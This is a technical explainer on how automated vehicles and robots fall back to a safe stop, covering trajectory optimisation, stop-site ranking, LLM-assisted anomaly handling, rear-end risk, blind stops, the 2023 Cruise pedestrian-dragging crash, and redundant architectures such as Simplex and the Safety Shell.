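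Unlike a car that has begun an MRM, Pek and Althoff's car can return to normal driving from a fail-safe trajectory if the danger passes. A manufacturer could use the same stored trajectory for both purposes, with different rules for what happens afterwards.

### The stop as an optimal control problem

The fail-safe planner must be fast, since many planners update their paths 20 times a second or more. Pek and Althoff therefore treat the stop as an optimal control problem, which means finding the controls over time that minimize a cost while respecting certain limits. For the car's motion along the road, the cost to minimize over the maneuver is

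$$J = w_a a^2 + w_j j^2 + w_1 \varsigma_1 + w_2 \varsigma_2^2.$$

Here $a$ is acceleration, $j$ is jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the $w$ terms are weights chosen by the engineers. The position $s$ must satisfy $s(t) \leq s_{\max}(t)$, where $s_{\max}(t)$ is the farthest point the car can reach at time $t$ without entering space that someone else might occupy. Acceleration also has a hard lower limit, which represents the strongest braking available.

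The terms $\varsigma_1$ and $\varsigma_2$ let the car exceed two gentler braking limits, but each excess increases the cost function. The car therefore brakes hard only when there is too little space for a gentler stop. An engineer could set one of these limits at the EU's 4 m/s².

The planner solves for speed first, then steering. For the steering, it represents the car as three circles and keeps each of them inside the free width of the road. It also accounts for the grip that steering leaves for braking. If the tires can provide 8 m/s² in total and a swerve uses 6 m/s², only $\sqrt{8^2-6^2} \approx 5.3$ m/s² remains for braking.

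Solving the two parts separately, with simplified equations for the car's motion, makes each problem convex. A convex problem has no false optimum where the solver could get stuck, so the solver finds the best answer quickly. But the two answers may not fit together in a complicated maneuver where speed and steering strongly affect each other. If the planner finds no workable combination, the car uses the previous fail-safe trajectory.

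An optimized stop can be sensitive to prediction errors. Because the objective function penalizes hard braking, the optimal stop tends to use most of the free distance, so a vehicle that is two meters closer than predicted can eliminate the remaining clearance. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging every obstacle by a safety margin to allow for the car's deviations from its planned path, and the same margin would absorb small prediction errors. Replanning helps with larger ones if the car detects them in time.

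### Ranking the places to stop

A collision-free path can still end in a bad place to stop. On a fixed route, engineers can decide in advance where stopping is allowed. *A Fail-Operational Control Architecture Approach and Dead-Reckoning Strategy* describes an automated bus at the port of Málaga in Spain, on a route with roundabouts, merging streets and intersections. The engineers marked where the bus may and may not stop, so that a failure would not make it stop instantly in the middle of a roundabout. They studied the gradual loss of satellite positioning. Without a known position, the bus's control system can't determine whether the bus has reached a permitted stopping place. Dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the vehicle's own movement, can replace satellite positioning for a while.

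A car that can go anywhere has to compare stopping places as it drives. *An Emergency Driving Intervention System Designed for Driver Disability Scenarios* uses a risk field for a car whose driver is incapacitated. The field combines road boundaries, obstacles and the position chosen for pulling over, and it temporarily ignores lane lines and traffic rules. The system assumes that the car's hardware works normally. That assumption is reasonable if the driver has fainted, but often false when an ADS starts an MRM.

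Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for starting an MRM, including flash ice, a failed internal power supply and violent interference by passengers. The reason affects which places are within reach. Flash ice makes firm braking impossible, for example, and a failing power supply limits how far the car can go. A planner should first discard the places it cannot reach, then compare the rest by the total risk of going there and staying there:

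$$r_i = p_i + h_i T_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of a death on the way to place $i$, and $h_i T_i$ is the risk of standing there, as in the earlier fleet model. In that model's invented example, each stop in a highway lane had a risk of $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. If the shoulder is ten times safer, moving there is worthwhile as long as the move adds a risk of less than $2.25 \times 10^{-4}$, or about one death in 4,400 attempts. A healthy car should easily stay below that limit. A car that cannot see into the next lane might not, and stopping in its lane could then be the better choice.

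This method depends on predicting whether the gap will stay open and whether the shoulder is free. If another car closes the gap, $p_i$ was too low. If the shoulder is already occupied, the car cannot stop there. The worst time to discover either error is halfway across the lane line, when the car blocks two lanes. A sensible design would keep a verified in-lane stop ready until the car has found a gap it can safely use, and would keep checking the shoulder as more of it comes into view.

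### Language models that choose the fallback

A ranking covers only the risks that someone anticipated. A delivery drone may locate its landing pad correctly but have no rule for burning debris on it. A large language model has enough general knowledge from its training text to recognize that landing there is a bad idea, but it may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this delay by dividing the work among three parts.

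**A fast detector** looks for unusual scenes. A small language model turns each observation from past normal operation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During operation, the detector compares the current embedding $e_t$ with the stored ones $e_i$. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}.$$

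The score is low if the robot has seen something similar before and high if it has not. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers set this threshold so that a chosen share of normal observations falls below it.

A slow reasoner then determines whether the anomaly matters. One model describes the camera image in words, and a large language model uses the description to select an answer from a fixed list. The answer either lets the robot continue or sends it to one of several prepared recovery regions, such as a grassy field where a drone can land.

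A controller keeps the robot safe while it waits for an answer, which the engineers assume will take at most $K$ time steps. As soon as the detector raises an alarm, the controller allows only movements that keep every recovery region within reach for those $K$ steps and keep normal operation possible.

The fast detector ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, using a model with about 120 million parameters. Sinha and colleagues report that this was 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet. If the ratio refers to that rate, a GPT-4 answer took about 18 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 250 meters. The small detector also identified anomalies more accurately than GPT-4 reasoning step by step. Models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy result might be different now, but a model that writes out its reasoning still takes longer than one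 comparison of embeddings. The tests included simulated and real drone flights, and simulations of real automated-vehicle failures.

Waiting is easier for a drone than for a car, because a drone can hover. Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h, it takes three seconds to determine whether an anomaly is dangerous, and one recovery option is a parking bay 60 meters ahead. The car would cover 42 meters while waiting and need another 24 to stop at 4 m/s², so it would overshoot the bay. To keep the bay within reach, the controller has to start slowing the car immediately, before the answer arrives.

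False alarms therefore slow the robot somewhat. If the threshold lets through 95% of normal observations, a detector that runs 20 times a second raises about one false alarm per second. At 99.9%, it raises one every 50 seconds. This may be tolerable because the slow reasoner can dismiss an alarm and the robot can carry on. ISO's rules would not allow a car to do the same during an MRM, so it would need to do this reasoning before the maneuver formally begins.

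The controller ensures that the robot can reach every option on the list, but the language model may still choose the wrong one. If the image description leaves out the people sitting in the field, the model may send the drone there. The assumed maximum delay can also be wrong. Sinha and colleagues estimate it from a strict output format and, for remote models, a simple field test of the network, but the network can be slower in operation than in testing. If the answer arrives late, the robot may no longer be able to reach the chosen place.

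### How the stop itself can cause a crash

Pek and Althoff's method leaves out the vehicles behind the car in its own lane because the law requires those drivers to keep a safe distance, though many do not. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues studied this problem for a remotely driven car that loses its radio connection and brakes in a straight line to a standstill. The car has no automation that could take over. The driver behind sees no red light or pedestrian, so has no reason to expect the stop.

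The starting positions came from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. Each frame in which a car or van was following another vehicle became the start of a simulation, for a total of about 186,000. The vehicle in front braked at 3.41 m/s², a figure used in road standards, or at half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay, then braked at a constant 3.41 m/s² in one model and more gradually in the other, which researchers normally use to simulate traffic flow. The table shows the share of simulations that ended in a rear-end collision.

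| Reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant model | Same: gradual model | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s²: constant model | Same: gradual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

The long reaction times are plausible. Brettin and colleagues cite a study of real driving in which the overwhelming majority of drivers reacted within two seconds, and American road designers allow 2.5 seconds. The stronger deceleration in the simulation is also below the EU's 4 m/s², so a maneuver can meet the EU's aim and still surprise the driver behind.

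The percentages are shares of simulated scenes, not predictions of how often crashes would happen. Successive frames show nearly the same situation, and all of them come from one stretch of road. The simulation leaves out how often connections fail and how often another car is following when they do. It also gives the following car no automatic emergency braking, which could prevent many of the collisions or make them less severe. At long reaction times, the results depend heavily on the driver model. The study does establish that ordinary following distances are often too short for an unexpected stop.

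A short calculation shows why gentler braking helps. If both cars travel at speed $v$ and brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of at least $v\tau$, where $\tau$ is the reaction time. At 50 km/h and 1.5 seconds that is 21 meters. If the front car brakes at a lower rate $a_1$ than the follower's $a_2$, and the two reach the same speed before the front car has stopped, the necessary gap is only

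$$g = \frac{a_1 a_2 \tau^2}{2(a_2 - a_1)}.$$

This comes to about 4 meters with the two rates in the study. The first result also explains why absolute braking strength matters less than one might expect. When Brettin and colleagues had both cars brake at up to 6.5 m/s², with a reaction time of one second and the gradual model, the collision rate was 10.3%, slightly above the 8.7% in the table.

The gentler stop also carries a risk because the car travels farther with nobody driving it. From 50 km/h, it needs 56 meters instead of 28, and 8 seconds instead of 4. If the car is pointing one degree off the lane's direction, it drifts about half a meter sideways during the harder stop and about one meter during the gentler one. With 0.9 meters of free space on each side, only the harder stop keeps it in the lane. The gentler stop also makes the car more likely to hit something ahead, which the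 simulation does not count.

Researchers in Munich have proposed that the remote driver always keep a "free corridor" in front of the car, long enough for it to stop in. This assumes that the car can still steer along the corridor by itself. A long corridor permits gentle braking but may force the remote driver to go unreasonably slowly, while a short one requires hard braking, which risks a rear-end collision. Someone hidden behind a parked van can also step into a corridor that looked clear.

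Brettin and colleagues conclude that immediate braking is a doubtful fallback for these cars. Under ISO 21448, they regard it as an insufficiency in the specification, because the car behaves as designed and the result is still hazardous. The resulting collisions would add to those that already happen, because human drivers rarely brake like this without a visible reason. If a heavy truck is following, the people in the front car face a much greater risk of serious injury. German rules for remote driving require a system for minimal risk maneuvers that is separate from automatic emergency braking, but do not specify what it must be able to do.

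A car with a working ADS has a better option, because it can adjust its braking to the space in front and behind. Suppose it is traveling at 50 km/h with another car 10 meters behind, and assumes the other driver will take two seconds to react and then brake at 3.41 m/s². Solving the formula for $a_1$ gives a braking limit of about 2.0 m/s², at which the car needs roughly 48 meters to stop. If the lane ahead is clear for that distance, the car can brake at this rate and avoid a collision at either end. If the lane is clear for only 30 meters, the car has to brake harder and accept more risk from behind, or steer out of the lane. It can choose between these responses only if its sensors still cover the road ahead and behind.

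## What must keep working to reach a safe stop

A car that has to stop may have just lost some of the functions it needs for stopping. Its planner can use a maneuver only if everything the maneuver depends on still works, so engineers have to decide in advance which functions must survive which faults.

### What each maneuver needs

The table compares three ways to end a highway trip early.

| Function | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Drive to an exit |
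|---|---|---|---|
| Power | For seconds | For perhaps half a minute | For minutes |
| Propulsion | Not needed | Often needed, to reach a gap or a wider shoulder | Needed |
| Braking | One stop, then holding still | The same, with finer control | Repeated braking in traffic |
| Steering | Needed unless the road is straight | Needed, including a lane change | Needed throughout |
| Computing | Enough to follow a lane or a stored path | Also has to find a gap and check the shoulder | Nearly the whole driving task |
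| Localization | Position within the lane | Also the edges and end of the shoulder | Also the route and the exit |
| Forward perception | Own lane, as far as the stopping distance | Also the shoulder | Full range for the speed driven |
| Side perception | Little | The side the car moves toward | Both sides |
| Rear perception | Helps to choose how hard to brake | Needed for the lane change | Needed |
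| Lights | Brake and hazard lights | Also turn signals | Also headlights at night |

The maneuvers toward the left need fewer functions, and need them for less time. A stop in the lane from 100 km/h takes seven seconds when braking at 4 m/s². An exit 3 kilometers ahead is more than two minutes away at 80 km/h, so a second fault has much more time to occur.

The rows also depend on one another. At night a camera detects little outside the headlight beams, so a car that loses its headlights also loses some forward perception. Almost everything depends on power. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that a vehicle capable of 120 km/h always keep enough power to brake to a complete stop, which takes about eight seconds and 139 meters at 4 m/s². It should then stay in place without power, for example with a parking brake that locks mechanically.

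The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) defined five "degraded states" that match lost abilities to maneuvers. In the first, the car has a harmless malfunction and finishes its shift. In the second, it completes its trip under tighter limits and returns to the depot. In the third, it pulls over at the side of the road. In the fourth, it has lost part of its main driving system, so a secondary system slows it gradually and steers it clear of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the main system has failed completely, and the car stops quickly in its lane. A car enters one of these states only if it has detected a failure and latched it, meaning kept it on record. An unnoticed perception error on working hardware is not latched, so the car continues to choose from its full set of maneuvers.

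### The blind stop

Forward perception is probably the hardest entry in the first column to guarantee, because it relies on exposed sensors and usually on learned components. Suppose every outward-facing sensor fails at once and the car brakes at 4 m/s² along its current path. The table shows how long the stop takes and how far other road users can move meanwhile, assuming a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s or runs at 3 m/s.

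| Initial speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Pedestrian walking | Pedestrian running | Another car at the same initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.7 s | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s | 9 m | 3 m | 6 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 24 m | 5 m | 10 m | 48 m |
| 100 km/h | 6.9 s | 96 m | 10 m | 21 m | 193 m |

The last picture of the road remains accurate for curbs, walls and the shape of the lane. For a person at sideways distance $y$ from the car's path who may move toward it at speed $u$, it is reliable only for a time $y/u$. The stop takes $v/a$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration. The picture therefore outlasts the stop only if

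$$v \leq \frac{a\,y}{u}.$$

A pedestrian at the curb, 0.9 meters from the path of a car traveling at 50 km/h, can walk into that path in 0.64 seconds. By then the braking car has covered 8 meters, is still traveling at 41 km/h and needs another 16 meters to stop. Anyone at the curb along those 16 meters could also step in front of it. The car is certain to stop before the pedestrian reaches its path only if it is traveling at no more than 9 km/h. Braking twice as hard, at 8 m/s², would raise that limit to 18 km/h but make a rear-end collision more likely.

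Vehicles ahead are less of a problem if the gap is long enough. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² from the same speed just as the sensors fail, the blind car needs a gap of 12 meters at 50 km/h and 48 meters at 100 km/h. At 100 km/h, that gap is a following time of 1.7 seconds, which many drivers do not keep but an automated car could. Crossing traffic is a bigger problem because a car approaching an intersection at 50 km/h covers 48 meters while the blind car stops from the same speed, so the sensors may not have detected it before they failed.

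These distances show what could happen during a blind stop, but most blind stops on a city street would probably end without a collision, because most people standing at a curb do not step into the road in any given 3.5 seconds.

### Why a fallback needs perception

A car making a safe stop must avoid other road users on the way. It therefore has to know where they are, and only perception can provide that information once the last observations are out of date. A car that relies on a safe stop to handle faults needs its perception to keep working until it has stopped.

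Shutting down is a good response to a fault in a driver assistance system because the driver is already watching the road and can take over. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. When it fails, it notifies the driver and stops working. In a driverless car, the same shutdown would leave nobody watching the road.

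The first step is the most open to challenge. As with stops in a traffic lane, a dangerous event can be tolerable if it is rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet loses all perception once per 10,000 hours of driving and that one blind stop in 1,000 kills someone. The result is $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, which equals the EU's indicative criterion. If total loss occurs only once per million hours, the result is 1% of the criterion. A manufacturer who plans a blind stop therefore has to show that the car will rarely need one, or that it will happen where it does little harm. The argument does not prove that every car needs perception during every stop.

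The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium takes the stricter position that vehicles should always keep the sensing and control needed for a controlled stop, even during a failure mitigation strategy. This is hard to reconcile with its own example of the insect swarm, because at least one sensor would have to keep working through the swarm for the vehicle to comply.

### A separate and simpler fallback

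One reply is that the car needs some of its perception to stop safely, but not all of it. Stopping is a smaller task than driving, so a second system with fewer sensors and its own computer might be enough. Ackermann developed such a system, called Safe Halt, for the research vehicles of the German project UNICARagil.

It depends on an emergency path from the normal driving system, which the fallback can follow after that system fails. An ordinary planned trajectory specifies where the car should be at each moment. If the car slows down for an obstacle, it falls behind that timetable and the rest of the plan no longer fits. The emergency path instead gives a series of positions, the direction the car should face at each one and a maximum speed for each place. Safe Halt may go slower than the maximum but never faster. It works roughly as follows:

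1. It reconstructs a continuous path from the stored points.
2. Its own sensors produce a list of objects around the car. The components include a commercial long-range radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors.
3. It checks whether any object conflicts with the path.
4. If one does, it lowers the planned speeds and sends the new trajectory to the controller that steers and brakes.

The fallback therefore only has to choose how fast to go. To do that, it mainly has to detect whether something is in the way, which a radar can often do without identifying the object. It does not need to recognize a traffic light or predict who will yield.

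Because Safe Halt is so simple, it cannot steer around an obstacle, and the car will hit anything that appears within its stopping distance. How good the stopping place is depends on the normal system, which chose it before failing. Radar echoes from people can be weak, and ultrasonic sensors usually reach only a few meters. With 5 meters of reliable range and no reaction time, a car braking at 4 m/s² can stop in time only from below 23 km/h, so at higher speeds it depends almost entirely on the long-range sensors.

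Ackermann hypothesized that Safe Halt would make an automated driving system fail-safe without any limitations, but the evaluation found it highly effective for only a subset of the possible fault combinations. Some such limit is unavoidable because the fallback still needs an estimate of the vehicle's own motion and a working controller, brakes and steering. The design passed its test cases, and Ackermann recommends validating it in public traffic. The hardest question there is how often the simpler sensors fail to detect a person.

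A separate system may also conflict with the standards, because ISO 23793-1 describes the minimal risk maneuver as a function within the ADS, not the job of a dedicated system. This conflict may be mostly a matter of definition, since a manufacturer could define the ADS to include the fallback. But someone would still have to show that a fault in the main system could not also disable the fallback. Duplicating computers and neural networks raises the same concern about shared faults on a larger scale.

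### A path from memory

A stored path could also replace perception entirely during the stop. The best version is Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectory, which already avoids everywhere detected road users could legally reach.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that other road users move legally. If the rules forbid a pedestrian at the curb from stepping out, the planner can ignore that movement and drive past at 50 km/h. If the planner allows for it, the formula above limits the car to about 9 km/h next to an occupied sidewalk. Human drivers also assume that pedestrians will stay on the curb, but they can still brake harder if somebody steps out, while a car that follows a stored path without sensors cannot respond.

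The memory may also be wrong before the stop begins. If a monitor takes half a second to confirm that a camera has failed, the newest reliable picture is half a second old when the maneuver starts, and a car at 50 km/h has traveled 7 meters in that time. Any earlier detection error also affects the path, so the path is better suited to a sudden loss of sensors than to a functional insufficiency.

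Finally, the car has to follow the path without seeing the road. Wheel sensors and gyroscopes can estimate its position for a few seconds, but errors in direction add up. An error of one degree puts the car 1.7 meters off the path after a stop from 100 km/h, which is enough to leave its lane. A stored path is most useful for the second or so before a simpler sensor system takes over.

### Driving only where a blind stop is tolerable

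A manufacturer could instead accept the blind stop and confine the vehicle to places where such a stop does little harm. At 10 km/h the car stops within a meter. At 30 km/h, the EU's limit for automated valet parking, it needs 9 meters, and a walking pedestrian can move 3 meters in that time. A shuttle on a fenced track could go faster if the fence keeps people out and no other vehicles cross the track.

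This reply is sound, but it excludes most of a robotaxi's intended uses. The restriction must also cover who may be nearby, not just speed and location. A slow delivery vehicle may be able to stop without perception at little risk on an empty industrial site, but not at the same speed outside a school. If the low risk depends on the site being empty, there must be a way to ensure that it still is, which again requires perception or a reliable gate.

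### Remote driving only where the car can stop itself

The question is most pressing for remotely driven cars, because the remote driver loses sight of the road when the radio link fails. If the car has no perception of its own, it has to stop blind every time the connection is lost.

Companies often present remote operators as a way to extend an ADS beyond its ODD. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, an automated car reaches a construction site that it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, no one can count on the ADS to take over and stop safely among the workers, because it was not designed for this place. J3016 does not resolve the problem because it treats the lost connection as a matter for failure mitigation, which is outside its scope.

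Their proposal would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out an MRM without a connection to the operator. This applies both to remote driving and to remote assistance, in which the operator only advises the ADS. A dedicated system in the vehicle would perform the maneuver, and the conditions it can handle would set the limits of a "teleoperation ODD".

Suppose an ADS can drive on a highway with a limit of 80 km/h in dry weather, and the dedicated system can also stop the car safely in rain. The car may then continue under remote control when it starts to rain. If neither system can work safely in snow, the car has to stop when snow begins, even if the remote driver can see well. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

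The main advantage is that safety no longer depends on the network. Cell towers fail or become congested for reasons a carmaker cannot control, and a second connection reduces the problem without removing it. If the car can always stop by itself, a lost connection is only an inconvenience, and Brettin and colleagues argue that engineers could develop the connection under ordinary quality management instead of giving it an ISO 26262 safety rating, a rating that would be hard to justify for a public network.

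The drawback is that remote operators can no longer help everywhere the ADS cannot continue. The dedicated system has to work in the conditions that were too difficult for the ADS, although it only has to stop the vehicle there. Brettin and colleagues concede that such a system is in effect level 4 automation, because no person is available if something goes wrong. This weakens the business case for remote driving, which companies often favor as a way to avoid building level 4. A simpler driver assistance function cannot replace the dedicated system, because its designers assumed a human would supervise it, and nobody can do so once the connection is lost.

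The proposal is a concept with a worked example and has not been tested on the road. It also depends on the car detecting the edge of the teleoperation ODD. If rain turns to snow and no monitor detects the change, the remote driver can continue into conditions where the car cannot stop safely. Brettin and colleagues allow for deliberate exceptions that need further study, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, when staying put could be more dangerous than driving without a backup.

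They refuse to call a blind stop an MRM for the same reason. To minimize risk, a system has to compare its options, which it cannot do without information about its surroundings. A critic could answer that the EU definition requires only a maneuver "aimed at" minimizing risk, and that braking blind is usually better than rolling on. The definition matters in practice under the German rules for remote driving, which require an MRM system but do not specify what it must be able to do. A brake controller that reacts to a lost signal may be enough if a blind stop counts as an MRM, but otherwise the car needs its own perception.

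### The Cruise accident of October 2, 2023

A car can also carry out a harmful maneuver even when its power, brakes, steering and sensors are working, as one did in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the accident in an analysis that Cruise later filed with a California regulator.

An empty Cruise robotaxi was crossing an intersection on a green light, next to a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h without braking. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's own impact.

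| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) before the point of impact |
| −0.3 s | The robotaxi correctly classifies the pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | It commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | It hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
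| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 s | It enters a degraded state because its wheel speeds do not match |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest for good |

The robotaxi had begun tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact. The paths it predicted for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected occupied space ahead, not because it recognized a person there.

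Exponent concludes that the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian may have been unavoidable, but Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points to Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds earlier would have prevented contact. That was the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane, so the software would have needed to respond instantly or slow down beforehand. Koopman thinks it had reason to slow down, because a collision a few feet away is a warning that something unpredictable may follow.

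The events after the first stop had clearer causes. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly based on where the impact occurred. After a serious frontal impact, the car was supposed to stay where it was, but after what it classified as a side impact, it would pull over to the outermost lane. To locate the impact, the software used object tracks from just before it. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and started a pullover, which was Cruise's way of reaching a minimal risk condition.

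The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a second error prevented this. Its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

A left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because a health monitor registered a malfunction when the pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 meters).

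Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident. The car was not in a degraded state before the impact, so Cruise's scheme for matching maneuvers to lost abilities did not restrict it. Koopman treats the case as a functional insufficiency. The car could not perceive the space directly in front of and beneath it, where its own body blocked the sensors. Perception of that space should have its own row in the table of functions, because a car that has just hit something must detect what is there before it moves.

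The software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so its failure to classify the pedestrian did not change its response. It had no equally cautious rule for the location of an impact. If it had treated every impact of uncertain location as frontal, the car would probably have stayed still.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the remedy as an update to the collision detection subsystem that would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The company estimated that, without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles would be about 39% if the true average were one every 10 million miles, and about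 5% if it were one every 100 million. One accident is weak evidence, but it favors the lower end of Cruise's range.

Cruise installed the update in its supervised test fleet and planned to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service. By January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025), Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving systems remained on public roads. The driverless fleet therefore never drove the miles needed to show whether the remedy worked for other collisions.

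Koopman recommends more broadly that, after any collision, the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. In this accident, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had already started moving again, one-twentieth of a second after stopping. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while, but the car would have needed only a locked brake and warning lights.

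## Redundant designs and the limits of duplicating learned components

A function that must survive a fault needs a second component to perform it when the first fails. Engineers have built this redundancy into aircraft, trains and power plants for decades, mostly to cope with random hardware failures. Adding a second computer makes a machine much safer because two separate computers rarely fail at the same time. But a second neural network may add very little if both networks learned from similar images, because they can miss the same pedestrian at the same moment.

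### Four established designs

The simplest arrangement is a pair of fail-silent computers. Both receive the sensor data and calculate commands, but only the active one controls the car. It sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to the standby computer, which takes control if several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. With a heartbeat every 10 milliseconds and a limit of three missed ones, the standby takes over after about 30 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels less than a meter. The design depends on the active computer going silent when something is wrong. If its neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the computer keeps sending heartbeats and steering commands, so the standby does not take over.

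In two-out-of-three voting, three channels do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them share. If one channel produces a wrong result, the other two outvote it, so the car keeps driving without a switch-over and no channel has to detect its own failure. After that only two channels are left, and if they later disagree, the voter cannot determine which is right. The voter can also fail, which is why the highway design that Drago and colleagues modeled has two voters. Identical channels are easy to compare because healthy ones give identical results, but they also share every mistake in their software. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a pair of identical channels therefore cannot detect a functional insufficiency. Channels with different software can, if the voter tolerates small differences between their outputs.

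The Simplex design has two deliberately unequal channels. A complex controller, which may contain learned components, normally drives the car, and a simple controller, which engineers can analyze thoroughly, is the backup. A decision module tracks the car's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the car safe. For example, if the simple controller can only brake, at 8 m/s², and the car is approaching a stationary truck at 20 m/s, the module has to switch while the truck is at least 25 meters away. The car then stops in time whatever the complex controller was doing, but only if the perception software has detected the truck.

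In a doer/checker design with a separate fallback, the doer plans a path, the checker tests it against safety rules, and the fallback stops the car if the path fails. Testing a path is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small enough to verify. In the basic version, however, the checker uses the doer's world model, which is the car's internal picture of its surroundings, so it can catch bad planning but not a pedestrian missing from that model.

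Several published designs therefore give the checker its own world model. This catches more errors, but the extra model can also contain objects that do not exist, and each of these can make the car brake hard for no reason. In one variant, the doer plans only through space that is free in both models. The car then drives around a nonexistent object instead of stopping for it, but it also drives more cautiously in general.

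### The Safety Shell

The fallback in a doer/checker design is usually simple, so it may be unable to handle the complicated situation in which the main system failed. It might stop the car in the fast lane or on a railroad crossing. Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell to avoid such stops where possible. It runs several complete driving channels, each with its own world model and planner, and ranks them by preference. An arbiter tests every channel's path against every channel's world model, so three channels require nine tests. One channel detecting a pedestrian is enough to rule out a path that would hit them, even if the other two channels detect nothing and would outvote it in a two-out-of-three system.

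The arbiter does not switch at the first warning. For each path it calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can continue before an emergency maneuver has to begin. Each channel also has a consideration time. The arbiter switches to another channel only when the time left on the current path has fallen to that channel's consideration time. Engineers can derive a channel's consideration time from how hard it should have to brake:

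$$\tau_i = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_i} - \frac{1}{a_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a_i$ is the deceleration the channel should need, and $a_{\max}$ is the hardest braking available. If $v$ is 20 m/s and $a_{\max}$ is 8 m/s², a channel that should brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² has a consideration time of about 1.6 seconds, and one that may brake at up to 4.5 m/s² has about 1.0 second. More desirable channels have longer consideration times, so the arbiter turns to them earlier.

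In one simulated case, the preferred channel places a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel places the same person close to it. The second channel's consideration time is 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waits when 1.6 seconds are left and switches a tenth of a second later. The second channel then continues the trip. The delay gives the preferred channel time to correct itself and lets a brief false detection disappear. If no channel had offered a safe path, the arbiter would have started an emergency maneuver with 0.4 seconds left.

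Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four other designs in simulation, at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. The table shows the results when channels failed to detect a pedestrian in the lane or a car approaching a junction.

| Design | World models | Collisions, one channel misses the object | Collisions, two channels miss it | Trips completed, one channel misses it | Trips completed, two channels miss it |
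|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Doer/checker | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Doer/checker with shared free space | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Main channel with two extra world models | 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When both of its channels missed the object, the two-channel Safety Shell crashed every time, as did a car with no checks. The three-channel version never crashed, but Hanselaar and colleagues had deliberately left its third channel unaffected. The test therefore shows that the arbiter uses a correct channel when there is one, but not how often there would be one. The researchers acknowledge that they know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, or how far their unknown insufficiencies overlap. The simulation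 also gave every backup world model the same ability as the main one, which they say probably makes the simpler designs look better than they are.

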